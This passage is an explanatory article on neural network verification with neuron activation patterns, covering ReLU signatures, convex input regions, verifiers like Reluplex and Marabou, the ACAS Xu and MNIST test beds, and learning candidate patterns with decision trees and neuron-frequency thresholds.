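# Inferring input-region properties from neuron activation patterns

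## What is a neuron activation pattern, and how can it imply an output?

A neural network classifier takes a list of numbers, such as the pixel values of an image, and computes a score for each possible class. It computes these scores using neurons, small arithmetic units arranged in layers. In one very common kind of network, each neuron outputs either a positive number or zero for a given input. A neuron activation pattern specifies which of the two happens for some of the neurons and leaves the rest open. For certain patterns, one can prove that the network gives the same class to every input that produces them. The proof covers a whole region of inputs, including inputs that nobody has collected. To check whether a new input belongs to the region, one runs the network once and looks at the neurons specified in the pattern.

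Inferring input properties from activation patterns is part of neural network verification, the attempt to prove statements about a trained network instead of only testing it on samples. *Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks* (Gopinath, Converse and colleagues, 2019) proposed activation patterns as properties that software could extract from a network automatically. The main later papers keep its definitions with small changes of notation.

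### Layers, scores and on/off states

In a feed-forward network, numbers travel one way, from the input through a series of hidden layers to the output. *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) defines a layer by a table of weights A, a list of biases b and an activation function f. The layer receives the vector x from the layer below and computes f(A·x + b), so each neuron computes a weighted sum, adds a constant and applies f. In a ReLU (rectified linear unit) network, f replaces negative numbers with zero, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), though the output layer normally omits it so that scores can be negative. If F is the function the whole network computes, F(X) is the list of scores for the input X, and the predicted class is usually the one with the highest score. Many classifiers end with a softmax, which turns the scores into probabilities. Softmax keeps the scores in the same order,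 so Gopinath and colleagues drop it and analyse the scores directly.

A neuron in a ReLU network is on for an input when its output is above zero and off when its output is zero. An off neuron contributes nothing to the next layer, and an on neuron passes its weighted sum along unchanged. The network is non-linear only because neurons switch between these states as the input changes. Once the state of every neuron is fixed, the network only adds and multiplies by constants, so the scores are a linear function of the input.

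An input's signature is the complete list of neuron states it produces. A pattern assigns on or off to some neurons and leaves the others free, and an input follows the pattern when its signature agrees on every neuron that the pattern fixes. With n hidden neurons there are at most 2ⁿ signatures and 3ⁿ patterns, since in a pattern each neuron can be on, off or free. Gopinath and colleagues call these patterns "decision patterns", while *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* (Geng, Le and colleagues, 2022) calls them "neural activation patterns", or NAPs.

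What a pattern should imply is an output property, usually that a given class scores highest. Write σ(X) for "X follows the pattern σ" and P for the output property. The claim is then

∀X: σ(X) ⇒ P(F(X))

or in words: for every input X, if X follows the pattern, then the property holds of the network's scores for X. Software engineers would call σ a precondition and P a postcondition. "Every input" here means every possible list of numbers, not every image in some dataset, and this makes the claim both strong and hard to establish. Note also that P concerns what the network outputs, not what is true. A proof that a pattern implies class "7" guarantees that the network will answer "7"; if the network is wrong about some of those images, the proof guarantees the mistakes too.

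### A network small enough for pencil and paper

Gopinath and colleagues illustrate all this on a network with two inputs, two hidden layers of two neurons each, and two output scores. All biases are zero. Writing N₁₁ and N₁₂ for the neurons of the first hidden layer and N₂₁ and N₂₂ for those of the second, it computes:

- N₁₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and N₁₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)
- N₂₁ = ReLU(0.5·N₁₁ − 0.2·N₁₂) and N₂₂ = ReLU(−0.5·N₁₁ + 0.1·N₁₂)
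- y₁ = N₂₁ − N₂₂ and y₂ = −N₂₁ + N₂₂

For the input (1, −1), the first layer gives N₁₁ = ReLU(2) = 2 and N₁₂ = ReLU(0) = 0. The second layer gives N₂₁ = ReLU(1) = 1 and N₂₂ = ReLU(−1) = 0. The scores are y₁ = 1 and y₂ = −1, so the network predicts class 1. The input's signature is N₁₁ on, N₁₂ off, N₂₁ on, N₂₂ off.

Half of the signature, N₁₁ on and N₁₂ off, is enough to determine the class without knowing the particular input. Since N₁₂ is zero, the second layer reduces to N₂₁ = ReLU(0.5·N₁₁) and N₂₂ = ReLU(−0.5·N₁₁). N₁₁ is positive, so N₂₁ is positive and N₂₂ is zero. Therefore y₁ is positive, y₂ is its negative, and the network outputs class 1. This reasoning doesn't depend on the values 1 and −1, so it holds for all of the infinitely many inputs that switch N₁₁ on and N₁₂ off, which form a wedge of the plane.

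Other patterns do not imply an output, such as the one in which both first-layer neurons are on. The input (1, 0) follows this pattern and gets the scores 0.3 and −0.3, so its class is 1. The input (4, 3) also follows it, with N₁₁ = 1 and N₁₂ = 7, but its second-layer values are 0 and 0.2 and its scores are −0.2 and 0.2, so its class is 2. One such input is enough to refute the claim that the pattern implies class 1, no matter how many other inputs that follow the pattern are in class 1.

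The formula also holds for a pattern that no input follows, but such a pattern is useless. In this network, N₂₁ and N₂₂ can never both be on, because N₂₁ is on only if N₁₁ is greater than 0.4·N₁₂, N₂₂ is on only if N₁₁ is less than 0.2·N₁₂, and neither N₁₁ nor N₁₂ can be negative. A pattern that fixes both as on therefore "implies" class 1 and also class 2, since no input can violate either implication. So a useful pattern needs inputs that follow it as well as a proof, and it helps to know how many there are. Gopinath and colleagues define the support of a pattern as the total probability of the inputs that follow it, but in practice they count the followers in a dataset, and "support" below means that count. Coverage is the corresponding share for one class, such as the fraction of all examples of a 7 that follow the pattern for 7.

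### What a verifier returns

The proof above took a few lines because the network has only four hidden neurons. For networks with hundreds, researchers use a verifier, a program that takes a network, a condition on the input and a condition on the output, and tries to determine whether every input that meets the first condition gives an output that meets the second. Reluplex, which Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) introduced, and its successor, Marabou, both recur in work on activation patterns.

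Given a pattern, a verifier of this type searches for an input that follows the pattern but violates the output property. If it establishes that no such input exists, it returns UNSAT, for "unsatisfiable", which proves that the pattern implies the property. If it finds one, it returns SAT and the input as a counterexample. It may also run out of time before doing either. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) codes the possible answers as 1, −1 and 0, with 0 for "inconclusive". A timeout should count as inconclusive, since the claim may be true or false.

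Verification times out often enough to matter. Katz and colleagues proved that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. Their tool, Reluplex, showed that a first test property held on 41 of 45 aircraft-control networks, which took about 110 hours of computing, and it reached no answer on the other four. A second property failed on 35 of 36 networks, but they later judged the behaviour acceptable because the property had poorly described what the system should do. The results also fall slightly short of proof, because the implementation used floating-point arithmetic, which rounds. Katz and colleagues state that their correction for rounding errors raises confidence but does not guarantee soundness.

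### The two test beds

Most experiments on activation patterns use one of two problems. One is MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images. Each image is a 28 by 28 grid of grey values, so a network receives 784 inputs. It returns ten scores, one per digit. The networks differ a good deal in size. For proofs, Gopinath and colleagues used one with ten layers of ten ReLU neurons, small enough for Reluplex to handle. For an experiment that needed no proof, they used a network with eight hidden layers, some of them convolutional (built from small filters that slide over the image), which classified 99.43% of images correctly. A result on MNIST may therefore come from either a toy network or a fairly serious classifier.

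MNIST also illustrates coverage. Geng and colleagues built a pattern for the digit 0 from the neurons that behave alike on all training images of a 0. Of the 980 test images of a 0, 967 follow the pattern, a coverage of 98.7%, but so do 20 images of other digits. A pattern with high coverage can still be too loose, and only a verifier can determine whether it implies its class.

The other test bed is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its developers first stored its decisions in a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, too large to fit comfortably on certified avionics hardware. They then explored neural networks that reproduce the table in less than 3 megabytes. According to Katz and colleagues, seven quantities describe each situation: the distance to the intruding aircraft, the angle at which it lies, its heading relative to the drone's, the speeds of the two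 aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. The developers used discrete values for the last two and trained a separate network for each of the 45 combinations, so each network has only five inputs.

The five outputs are advisories: clear of conflict (no turn needed), weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. A weak turn is 1.5 degrees a second and a strong one is 3. The lowest score marks the best advisory, contrary to the usual convention, so the output property "the advisory is clear of conflict" means that clear of conflict has the lowest score. Each network has six hidden layers of 50 neurons, or 300 ReLUs in total, so in theory it has up to 2³⁰⁰ signatures, roughly a 2 followed by 90 zeros.

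Gopinath and colleagues used 384,221 labelled inputs to study one of the 45 ACAS Xu networks. One pattern they learned for "clear of conflict" fixes neurons only in the fifth hidden layer and has a support of 109,417, about 28% of the data. ACAS Xu also suits this kind of research because its five inputs all have a physical meaning, so an expert in collision avoidance can read a certified region and judge whether the advice in it is sensible, which is much harder with 784 pixels.

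### Why look inside the network at all

A verifier needs a statement to verify, but for a trained classifier the source of that statement is far from obvious. No engineer can write down which arrays of pixels show a 7. Bollig makes the same point about dogs and cats, and adds that if we could write such a definition, we would probably not need the network. Geng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications*, call this a chicken-and-egg problem because people use machine learning when they lack a precise definition, but verification requires one.

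The standard alternative is to prove a weaker property. Take an input whose class is known, draw a norm ball around it (all inputs in which no pixel or sensor value differs by more than some ε) and prove that the class stays the same throughout. Katz and colleagues did this for five points on an ACAS Xu network. For one point, Reluplex proved that the advisory stays the same for changes of up to 0.025, but it found an input with a different advisory at 0.05. Such a proof covers only the neighbourhood of one known input, and Geng and colleagues argue in both papers that these neighbourhoods are too small to include new data. Properties can also be stated in terms of activation patterns, which group inputs by how the network processes them, so two inputs can match the same pattern even when their pixel values differ widely.

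Software engineering has an earlier version of this idea. A conventional program branches at every "if", and the conditions an input must meet to take a particular path are called path constraints. A ReLU neuron behaves like a small "if" because it passes on its weighted sum when the sum is positive and outputs zero otherwise. A signature corresponds to a complete path, and a pattern to a few of the branches taken along it. Gopinath and colleagues also make this comparison. It is imperfect because a programmer usually had a reason for each "if", whereas nobody chose what makes a given neuron switch on.

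Inferring preconditions from observed behaviour is also older than its use on networks. Daikon, a tool that Michael Ernst and colleagues described in 2007, runs a program repeatedly, records the values of its variables and reports conditions that held every time as "likely invariants". Patterns learned from data are likewise only candidates until a verifier proves them. Gopinath and colleagues cite Daikon as a predecessor and note that none of this earlier work dealt with neural networks, which have a simpler structure than ordinary programs (no loops or pointers) but can be vastly larger.

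### From 2019 to the present

Gopinath and colleagues presented their paper at a software engineering conference in November 2019, using Reluplex as the verifier. *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2023, changed the purpose more than the mathematics. It treated one pattern per class as a specification, a statement of what the network ought to do, and used Marabou to check it. In the follow-up, *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications*, published in final form in May 2025, Geng, Wang and colleagues asked how many of the fixed neurons such a specification needs.

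*NEUROLOGIC* (2025), inspired by these patterns, extracted logical rules from Transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, in a sentiment-analysis task. Its rules come from data and approximate the network's behaviour, so they are closer to candidates than to proved patterns. In *Prophecy*, Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman (2025) turned the 2019 prototype into a command-line tool that calls Marabou itself. They also loosened the definition of a pattern, so a rule can require a neuron to be on or off, or its value to be above or below any threshold, such as 5.02. They demonstrated the tool at the software engineering conference ICSE in April 2026.

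Other work from 2026 applies the idea to related problems. *Neuron Activation-based Computation of Logical Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (September 2026) uses neuron activations to explain a network's decisions in logical form. *BernBRS* (November 2026) starts from a set of target outputs and looks for the inputs that lead to them. Each of its activation patterns consists of a box of inputs and an interval for each neuron's value, so "on" and "off" are two very wide intervals among many possible ones.

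## Which inputs follow a given pattern?

An activation pattern is defined by the states of neurons, unlike a norm ball, whose formula describes its inputs directly. Running the network and looking at the neurons shows whether a single input follows the pattern. To reason about all the inputs that follow it, one has to translate the pattern into conditions on the inputs themselves. How simple those conditions are depends on which neurons the pattern fixes.

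### Why the region of a closed pattern is convex

The simplest case is a neuron in the first hidden layer with weights w and bias b, which is on when w·X + b > 0 and off when w·X + b ≤ 0. The inputs where w·X + b = 0 form a hyperplane, which is a line if the network has two inputs and a plane if it has three. Fixing the neuron's state restricts the input to one side of that hyperplane.

A deeper neuron is harder because it adds up the outputs of other neurons, and those outputs have a kink wherever a neuron switches. A closed pattern removes the kinks, since for every neuron it fixes, it also fixes everything that feeds into that neuron, down to the first layer. Gopinath and colleagues prove by induction over the layers that linear inequalities then describe the region. The claim they establish is that every neuron N in a closed pattern σ has constants W and b such that

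N(X) = ReLU(W·X + b) for every input X that follows σ.

In the first layer, the claim holds by definition, with the neuron's own weights and bias. For a neuron N in a higher layer, suppose the claim holds for all the pattern's neurons in the layers below. N computes ReLU(w₁·M₁(X) + … + wₚ·Mₚ(X) + c), where M₁ to Mₚ are the neurons directly beneath it. Because σ is closed, it specifies whether each of these is on or off. Those that are off output zero, and each one that is on outputs Wᵢ·X + bᵢ. A weighted sum of such expressions is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant, so N has the required form too.

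Each neuron in the pattern adds one linear inequality, W·X + b > 0 if it is on and W·X + b ≤ 0 if it is off. A closed pattern that fixes 40 neurons gives 40 inequalities.

The converse must also hold, meaning that every input that satisfies the inequalities follows the pattern. Gopinath and colleagues do not explain this direction explicitly. Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025) do so for complete signatures in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, and the same reasoning covers closed patterns. The first-layer inequalities are the true on/off conditions, so an input that satisfies them puts the first layer in the right states. The second-layer formulas assume exactly those states, so they are correct for this input, and the second layer is also in the right states. The same argument applies to each later layer.

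These inequalities define a convex set, meaning that the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. Along such a line, W·X + b takes values between those at the two ends, so if both ends satisfy an inequality, every point between them does too. *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (Hanin and Rolnick, 2019) gives a similar proof for any activation function made of straight pieces, provided the pattern records which piece each neuron is on.

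### What a complete signature adds

A signature fixes every hidden neuron, so it is a closed pattern and its region is convex. Throughout that region the whole network also reduces to F(X) = W·X + b. (Mathematicians call such a function affine, since it adds a constant to a linear one.) Vincent and Schwager (2022), in *Reachable Polyhedral Marching (RPM)*, write it as a product of matrices. For two hidden layers without biases, the product is

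F(X) = A₃·D₂·A₂·D₁·A₁·X

where A₁, A₂ and A₃ are the tables of weights. D₁ and D₂ are zero except on the diagonal, which has a 1 for each neuron that is on and a 0 for each that is off.

Any single input then yields a valid property without a verifier. Running the network on the input gives its signature and predicted class. Multiplying out the formula turns "this class scores highest" into one linear inequality in the inputs for each rival class. Together with the signature's own inequalities, these define a convex region that contains the original input and on which the network always predicts the same class.

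The extra inequalities are needed because a signature alone may not determine the class. For example, suppose a network has one input x, one hidden neuron A = ReLU(x), and scores y₁ = A and y₂ = 1. The signature "A on" covers all x > 0, but the prediction changes from class 2 to class 1 at x = 1. Adding the condition that class 1 scores highest narrows the region to x > 1. Gopinath and colleagues state the result for convex output properties. "Class 7 scores highest" is convex because it only requires one score to exceed each of the others. "Class 7 does not score highest" isn't convex, and adding it could break the region into pieces. Their main reservation about properties built this way is that the regions are often tiny.

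Many of a signature's inequalities are usually redundant. Stargalla and colleagues work through a network with inputs x and y and six hidden neurons. One of its signatures gives the conditions x > 0, y > 0, −y ≤ 0, y − x > 0, y > 0 again, and 0 ≤ 0. These reduce to x > 0 and y > x, and on that wedge the output is −x.

Gaines and Bi (2026), in *Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks*, prove that in a fully connected network with d inputs, the regions of complete signatures have on average at most 2d faces, however wide or deep the network is. This holds for all weights except a set of probability zero. For comparison, a square (d = 2) has four sides and a cube (d = 3) has six. They prove the limit by removing neurons one at a time and counting how many regions and faces disappear with each. An ACAS Xu network has five inputs and 300 neurons, so a complete signature gives 300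 inequalities, of which on average at most ten are needed to define its region.

The small MNIST network that Gopinath and colleagues verified has a limit of 20 faces. Its first layer has only ten neurons, and the rest of the network depends on the image only through the ten weighted sums those neurons compute, so the network effectively has ten inputs. Counting all 784 MNIST inputs would give a limit of 1,568 faces, which looks useless for a network of 100 neurons.

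### The example network, wedge by wedge

In the two-input network of Gopinath and colleagues, all biases are zero, so multiplying an input by a positive number never changes its signature. Every region is therefore a wedge with its tip at the origin, and the wedge's angle gives its share of any disc centered there. Only six of the 16 conceivable signatures occur, and y₂ = −y₁ in all six.

| N₁₁, N₁₂ | N₂₁, N₂₂ | Angle | Share of disc | y₁ | Class |
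|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| on, off | on, off | 90° | 25% | 0.5x₁ − 0.5x₂ | 1 |
| on, on | on, off | 68.2° | 18.9% | 0.3x₁ − 0.7x₂ | 1 |
| on, on | off, off | 10.5° | 2.9% | 0 | tie |
| on, on | off, on | 11.3° | 3.1% | 0.4x₁ − 0.6x₂ | 2 |
| off, on | off, on | 90° | 25% | −0.1x₁ − 0.1x₂ | 2 |
| off, off | off, off | 90° | 25% | 0 | tie |

The closed pattern "N₁₁ on, N₁₂ off" means x₁ − x₂ > 0 and x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0. The boundary lines meet at a right angle, so the region is a 90° wedge that opens downwards and covers 25% of the disc. The region includes its edge along x₁ + x₂ = 0 but not the one along x₁ − x₂ = 0, because "off" includes the value zero and "on" does not.

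Both conditions are necessary. If we drop the second and require only that N₁₁ be on, the input (1, 0.9) qualifies, with N₁₁ = 0.1 and N₁₂ = 1.9. The second layer computes N₂₁ = ReLU(0.05 − 0.38) = 0 and N₂₂ = ReLU(−0.05 + 0.19) = 0.14, so the scores are −0.14 and 0.14 and the network predicts class 2. If we drop the first condition instead, the input (−1, 0) qualifies, but it switches every neuron off and produces a tie.

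### Layer patterns and unions of convex pieces

The layer pattern "N₂₁ on" fixes only one neuron, in the second layer. The first two rows of the table satisfy it. Their wedges are adjacent and together span about 158°, or 44% of the disc. This region is all of class 1, because N₂₁ and N₂₂ are never on together, so y₁ exceeds y₂ exactly when N₂₁ is on. It is also convex, because two adjacent wedges with a combined angle below 180° form a single convex wedge. The inequalities x₁ − x₂ > 0 and 3x₁ − 7x₂ > 0 define the region.

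The inputs that follow a given pattern can form separate regions, even in a network with a single input x. Let the first layer compute A = ReLU(x) and B = ReLU(−x), and let the second layer contain one neuron, C = ReLU(A + B − 1). Since A + B equals |x|, C is on exactly when |x| exceeds 1. The pattern "C on" therefore holds in two separate regions, x < −1 and x > 1. For example, −2 and 2 both follow the pattern, but their midpoint, 0, does not.

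These pieces correspond to different states of the first layer. For x > 1, A is on and B is off; for x < −1, A is off and B is on. Gopinath and colleagues use this idea to split up any layer pattern. They extend the pattern with each possible combination of states for the neurons that feed into the layer. Every extended pattern is closed, so its region is convex, and each input that follows the layer pattern follows exactly one extended pattern. The region of a layer pattern is therefore a union of convex pieces, some of them empty. If the layer pattern implies an output property, so does every extended pattern.

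The argument also applies to patterns that span several layers. The class patterns of Geng and colleagues fix some neurons throughout the network and leave others free. Filling in the free neurons below each fixed one splits such a pattern in the same way. In their illustration, a network with four hidden neurons divides the plane into 11 regions, and the pattern that fixes only one second-layer neuron as on covers five of them.

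There can be very many pieces. The fifth hidden layer of an ACAS Xu network has four layers of 50 neurons below it, so in principle a pattern in that layer splits into 2²⁰⁰ closed patterns. Most of these must be empty, but many are not. Gopinath and colleagues extracted the closed patterns behind 5,532 of the inputs that follow their "clear of conflict" pattern for this layer. This gave 3,600 separate properties, so each convex piece contained about 1.5 of those inputs on average.

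The surface on which a deeper neuron switches is a "bent hyperplane". Gaines and Bi explain that it is flat within each region defined by the earlier layers and bends where it crosses an earlier neuron's switching surface. It can intersect itself or be disconnected. In the one-input network, the surface for C is the pair of points −1 and 1.

Convexity is useful mainly for computation. A linear programming solver can quickly find a point in a convex region defined by linear inequalities, or show that the region is empty. For a layer pattern, one must either run the solver on each convex piece of the region or use a verifier that handles piecewise-linear functions. However, a layer pattern can include inputs that are far apart without including everything between them, which a convex region cannot do.

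### Finer patterns, coarser patterns and what happens to a proof

Fixing one more neuron adds a condition, so it can only shrink the region or leave it unchanged, while freeing a neuron can only enlarge it or leave it unchanged. One pattern is finer than another if it fixes all the same neurons in the same states, plus at least one more. This ordering is partial because many pairs of patterns can't be compared. For example, neither "N₁₁ on" nor "N₁₂ off" is finer than the other, because each fixes a neuron that the other leaves free.

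A proof that every input following σ gets class 1 also covers any finer pattern σ′, because every input that follows σ′ also follows σ. The proof may not cover a coarser pattern, because the larger region may contain a counterexample, as happened with (1, 0.9) when we freed N₁₂. An input that refutes a pattern also refutes every coarser version of it. Geng and colleagues describe this by saying that the verifier is monotone in the ordering, and they rely on it when they search for patterns with as few fixed neurons as possible.

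One could therefore make almost any pattern provable by refining it, but each new condition may exclude inputs that one wanted to cover.

The ordering compares lists of neurons, so one region can lie inside another even when the ordering does not relate their patterns. The wedge of "N₁₁ on, N₁₂ off" lies inside the wedge of "N₂₁ on", but the two patterns have no neuron in common, so neither is finer than the other. When patterns are not comparable, the number of fixed neurons is also a poor guide to the size of the region. Freeing either neuron of "N₁₁ on, N₁₂ off" would break the proof, but "N₂₁ on", which fixes a single neuron one layer up, certifies a region almost twice as large.

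The direction of the symbol ≤ differs between the original papers. In 2023 Geng and colleagues put the finer pattern on the smaller side, so that ≤ matches the inclusion of regions. In this order, an input follows a pattern when its signature is ≤ the pattern, and the largest element is the empty pattern, which every input follows. In an example from their conference slides, a signature of six neurons is ≤ a pattern that fixes five of them, which is ≤ a pattern that fixes two, which is ≤ the empty pattern.

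In 2025 Geng and colleagues reversed the ordering symbol. In their patterns, 1 means on, 0 means off and \* means free. The empty pattern ⟨\*, \*, \*, \*⟩ is the smallest element, and the chain goes up through ⟨1, 0, \*, \*⟩ and ⟨1, 0, 1, \*⟩ to the complete signature ⟨1, 0, 1, 0⟩. This direction suits the paper's aim, since a "minimal" pattern is then one with nothing provable below it. The definition's wording contradicts its formula about which pattern "subsumes" the other, but the examples and algorithms follow the formula.

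### How many signatures occur

A network with N hidden neurons rarely produces all 2^N possible activation patterns, because the neurons don't switch independently. The first layer restricts which states the second can take, and with few inputs even the first layer cannot take every combination of states. For example, three lines in general position cut the plane into seven parts, so three first-layer neurons with two inputs produce seven of the eight combinations.

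For a single hidden layer of m neurons and n inputs, Hanin and Rolnick quote the classical count of regions formed by hyperplanes in general position. The count is the sum of the number of ways to choose 0, 1, 2 and so on up to n of the m neurons. If m is much larger than n, the count is close to mⁿ/n!. If m is no larger than n, all 2^m activation patterns occur.

A deeper neuron can switch on and off repeatedly along a line, and in carefully constructed networks the number of regions grows exponentially with the number of layers. Hanin and Rolnick prove that random networks do not behave like this. When a network has N neurons and n inputs, with N at least as large as n, the average number of regions per unit of volume is at most (T·N)ⁿ/n!, where T depends on how steep the neurons' responses are and how concentrated the biases are. Depth does not appear in the formula. The reason is easiest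 to see with one input, where a new region begins each time a neuron switches. A neuron switches many times only if its weighted sum crosses zero repeatedly, which requires very large or very well-coordinated weights.

The theorem applies throughout training only if T stays moderate, which nobody has proved. Hanin and Rolnick therefore counted regions in networks during training. On two-dimensional slices through the MNIST input space, the count began near N²/2 and changed little over 20 passes through the data. They also tried to force the count up by making a network of 96 neurons memorise random points in the plane with random labels. The formula predicts 96²/2 = 4,608 regions for this network. Training raised the count by only a small constant factor, leaving it far below the 2⁹⁶ (about 8 × 10²⁸) possible activation patterns.

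Exact counts on small networks agree with this. Vincent and Schwager start from one region, use linear programming to find its non-redundant inequalities, and cross each corresponding face into the neighbouring region, repeating until they have covered the space. A random network with two inputs and 20 neurons had 166 regions, compared with the 200 given by N²/2 and the roughly one million (2²⁰) possible on/off patterns. A trained network with 40 neurons had 248, well below the formula's 800. Their largest case, a model of an aircraft that steers along a runway by camera, had 93,298 regions within the range they examined, which took 44 hours to enumerate.

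For an ACAS Xu network, the same rule of thumb gives 300⁵/5!, or about 20 billion signatures, which is a tiny fraction of 2³⁰⁰ but still too many to list. For the ten-by-ten MNIST network, the theorem taken literally gives no reduction from 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, because the network has more inputs (784) than neurons (100). If we count the ten first-layer sums as the inputs instead, the estimate falls to about 28 trillion.

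Published counts don't always measure the same thing. Stargalla and colleagues found six different definitions of a "linear region" in the literature, some based on signatures and others on the function the network computes. Two signatures can yield the same function, as the two ties in the table do. Some regions are infinitely thin. In the network that computes |x| − 1, A and B are both off only at x = 0, so the region for that signature is a single point. In Stargalla and colleagues' six-neuron example, seven of the 64 signatures occur, and two of those have only a ray as their region. Hanin and Rolnick exclude such regions by using strict inequalities for off neurons as well as on neurons.

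Stargalla and colleagues also prove that exact counting is #P-hard even for one hidden layer, so an efficient method almost certainly does not exist. With two or more hidden layers, even an estimate within an exponential factor cannot be computed efficiently under standard assumptions. Checking one given signature is easier, since a linear program can determine whether any input produces it. Running the network once on a chosen input is easier still, and gives a signature that certainly occurs.

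## How are candidate patterns learned from data?

Running a network on a dataset gives one signature per example, and examples of the same class usually share many neuron states. Two established methods turn these shared states into candidate patterns. Gopinath and colleagues train a decision tree on one layer at a time, which gives many small patterns. Geng and colleagues get one large pattern per class by counting how often each neuron is on across that class. Both methods are quick because they don't call a verifier while learning, but their patterns are only candidates until they are verified.

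### Growing a decision tree on one layer

A decision tree sorts examples by a series of yes/no tests, and here each test checks whether one neuron is on. The procedure has six steps:

1. Choose a layer and an output property, such as "class 1 scores highest".
2. Run the network on every input in the dataset. Record the on/off states of the layer's neurons and whether the output has the property.
3. Train a tree to predict the property from the states. The training algorithm picks the neuron that best separates the inputs with the property from those without it, splits the data on that neuron, and repeats this within each part.
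4. Follow each path from the top of the tree to a leaf (an end point) that predicts "yes". The tests along the path make up a layer pattern.
5. Keep only the patterns from pure leaves, where every input has the property. A leaf with 66 inputs that have it and 3 that don't is impure.
6. Rank the remaining patterns by support, so that the verifier can start with those that cover the most data.

The property concerns the network's own output, so the true labels in the dataset are not used. If the properties of interest are the classes, a single tree can predict the class directly and give patterns for every class.

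Gopinath and colleagues illustrate this with five inputs to their two-input network:

| Input | N₁₁ | N₁₂ | Class 1 scores highest? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, −1) | on | off | yes |
| (1, 0) | on | on | yes |
| (0, 1) | off | on | no |
| (4, 3) | on | on | no |
| (1, −1) | on | off | yes |

Their tree gives the same pattern that was proved earlier with algebra, "N₁₁ on, N₁₂ off", with a support of two. The inputs (1, 0) and (4, 3) have identical first-layer states but different classes, so no tree on this layer can separate them, and they end up in the same impure leaf.

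The second layer does separate them. N₂₁ is on for all three "yes" rows and off for both "no" rows, so a tree on that layer needs only one test and yields the pattern "N₂₁ on", with a support of three. The choice of layer therefore matters a good deal. Gopinath and colleagues warn against choosing a layer too close to the output, where one pattern may cover every input of the class and so reveal little about how the network reached its answer.

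The example also shows that a tree can easily learn a pattern that does not imply the class. To learn both conditions, the tree must have tested N₁₁ first, but splitting on N₁₂ gives less mixed groups in these five rows. Gini impurity, a common measure of how mixed a group is, is the chance that two random draws from the group have different answers. It is 0.48 for the whole table and falls to an average of 0.27 after a split on N₁₂, compared with 0.30 after a split on N₁₁. Splitting on N₁₂ first produces a pure leaf immediately, so the tree stops there with the pattern "N₁₂ off". This pattern has the same support of two and fits all five rows, but it does not imply class 1, because the input (−1, 0) satisfies it and produces a tie.

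### The ACAS Xu run

Gopinath and colleagues trained a tree on each layer of their ACAS Xu network, using all 384,221 inputs. Training took about 45 seconds per layer. They list results for five of the six hidden layers. The number of patterns per advisory and layer ranges from 734 to 3,923, and the total is 44,971.

Most of these patterns cover few inputs. In the fifth layer, the 776 patterns for "weak left" have a combined support of 3,742, or fewer than five inputs each on average, and the largest covers 120. "Clear of conflict" is by far the most common advisory and has much larger patterns. Its 1,924 patterns in the second layer cover 219,149 inputs, and one of them covers 51,709, nearly a quarter. Ranking patterns by support is therefore essential, since a few cover a large share of the inputs and verifying all 44,971 would be impractical.

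The leaves of a tree don't overlap, so their supports can be added up. In the third layer, the pure leaves for all five advisories together contain 305,927 inputs, or 80% of the dataset. The other 20% presumably ended up in impure leaves, which give no pattern. (The published total for "clear of conflict" in the fifth layer is 2,237,734, almost six times the size of the dataset, so it must be a misprint.)

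### Counting how often each neuron is on

Geng and colleagues use a simpler procedure. They take all the training examples of one class, run the network on each, and compute for every hidden neuron the share p of examples that switch it on. They then choose a frequency threshold δ and apply one rule to each neuron:

- if p ≥ δ, the pattern fixes the neuron as on;
- if p ≤ 1 − δ, the pattern fixes it as off;
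- otherwise the neuron stays free.

The threshold must be above 0.5, since otherwise the rule could fix the same neuron as both on and off.

They demonstrate the method on a network with six hidden neurons that separates green points from red points in a plane. The ten red points produce three signatures:

| Signature | Red points |
|---|---|
| on, on, off, off, on, off | 7 |
| off, on, off, off, on, off | 2 |
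| on, on, off, off, on, on | 1 |

At δ = 1.0, only the four neurons in the middle qualify, so the pattern is "free, on, off, off, on, free". (The paper prints it with the fourth and fifth states swapped.) Lowering δ to 0.9 adds the sixth neuron as off, because it is off for nine of the ten points. Lowering δ to 0.8 adds the first neuron as on, so the pattern fixes all six.

Lowering δ makes the pattern finer and its region smaller. Geng and colleagues call this "relaxing" because it loosens the requirement that every example follow the pattern, although the pattern itself becomes stricter. A neuron that qualifies at one threshold also qualifies, in the same state, at every lower one, so the patterns for a class form a chain from coarse to fine. A proof at δ = 0.99 therefore also covers the patterns at 0.95 and 0.90.

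### The trade-off for the digit 0

For MNIST, Geng and colleagues learned patterns from the training images at four thresholds and counted how many of the 10,000 test images follow them. The columns below for all ten digits show the sum of the counts for each digit.

| δ | Images of a 0 that follow the pattern for 0 (of 980) | Images of other digits that follow it | Coverage, all ten digits | Images that follow another digit's pattern, all ten digits |
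|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 967 | 20 | 97.5% | 208 |
| 0.99 | 775 | 1 | 78.2% | 24 |
| 0.95 | 376 | 0 | 29.2% | 1 |
| 0.90 | 111 | 0 | 7.8% | 0 |

Lowering the threshold δ from 1.0 to 0.99 excludes 19 of the 20 images of other digits, but also 192 images of a 0. The next step excludes the last image of another digit and 399 more images of a 0. On the test images, lowering the threshold further only reduces coverage. At 0.90, coverage is lowest for the digit 5, with only 24 of its 892 images following the pattern. The paper's main result, at δ = 0.99, is a proof for the digit 1's pattern, which covers 84% of that digit's test images.

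At the highest threshold, δ = 1.0, a single unusual example is enough to exclude a neuron from the pattern. The examples include images that the network misclassifies, because this method groups them by their true labels. The larger and messier the dataset, the fewer neurons remain in the pattern. Geng and colleagues report that no pattern exists at δ = 1.0 on CIFAR10, a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes, presumably because no neuron behaves the same way on every photograph of a class.

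### Why coverage falls below the threshold

The pattern learned for class 0 at δ = 0.99 covers 79% of that class's test images. Coverage falls short of 99% mainly because the paper's algorithm measures a different quantity from the one in its definition of δ, rather than because the test images are unfamiliar.

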